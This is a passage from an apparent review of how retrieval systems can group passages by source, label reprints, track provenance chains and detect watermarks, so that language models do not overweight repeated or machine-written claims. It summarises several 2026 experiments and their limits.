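The advantage depends on grouping passages correctly. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, measured the effect of grouping errors. Their method removes exact copies within each group, combines the remaining passages and gives the model one record per group. They kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only the number of records the words were divided into. Splitting text from one source into four records raised the probability of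 the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points across four small open models. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. A system that wrongly merges separate sources could therefore make a model underconfident about well-supported claims.

Liu and colleagues supplied the groups in their experiment, so it does not show that a system could find them. In a more realistic test, they rewrote one marketing brief as four texts of different genres. The effect of grouping varied between models and sometimes reversed, and the order of the texts also affected the results.

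Combining passages within a group seems better than keeping one page and discarding the rest. In the fictional-events experiment by Ross and colleagues, adding documents of different genres about the same event increased the number of correct answers by 17% to 47%. Keeping only one document would lose this benefit, but a combined record could keep the extra detail and still count as one source.

### Telling the model where pages came from

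A system could instead keep every page and tell the model which ones share an origin. Metales and colleagues tested this by adding a note that three identical reports were reprints of one wire story. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, down from 76%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79%, down from 100%. The two small models hardly changed. When the reports had different wording and the note described them as rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of the false claims, and the note did not significantly reduce acceptance by the other three models.

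Even Gemini 2.5 Pro did not treat the copies as a single source. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report, so it should have accepted about 64% again if it had counted the three reprints as one. Instead, the note seems to have led it to reject the claim. When it could answer "Unsure", it did so every time, which is more sensible for an unverified report about an unknown person.

Such notes require a record of where each page came from. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a system that stores the chain of sources behind each claim and raises the claim's grade when an independent chain supports it. Chains that share an upstream source or a model family don't count as independent, so a second article by the same model would not raise the grade. The system correctly withheld the upgrade in all eight control cases, but these tests only checked whether the software followed its rules,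 and in one of them the supposedly independent sources were both Wikimedia projects. The method also needs records that ordinary webpages lack. It may work better for a firm's own files, since the firm can record who or what wrote each document.

A watermark could identify machine-written pages without a record. *SentinelRAG* (2026) describes a common design in which a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model favours green ones as it writes. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token human text should contain about 100 green tokens. A count of 130 would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

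*SentinelRAG* explains that a watermark's signal weakens in RAG because a second model reads the page and writes the answer in its own words. This makes it harder for a publisher to prove that a system used its documents, but a system can still check its sources by testing each page before the model reads it. However, paraphrasing can erase the watermark, and the check works only for models whose developers add one and let others test for it. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the page.
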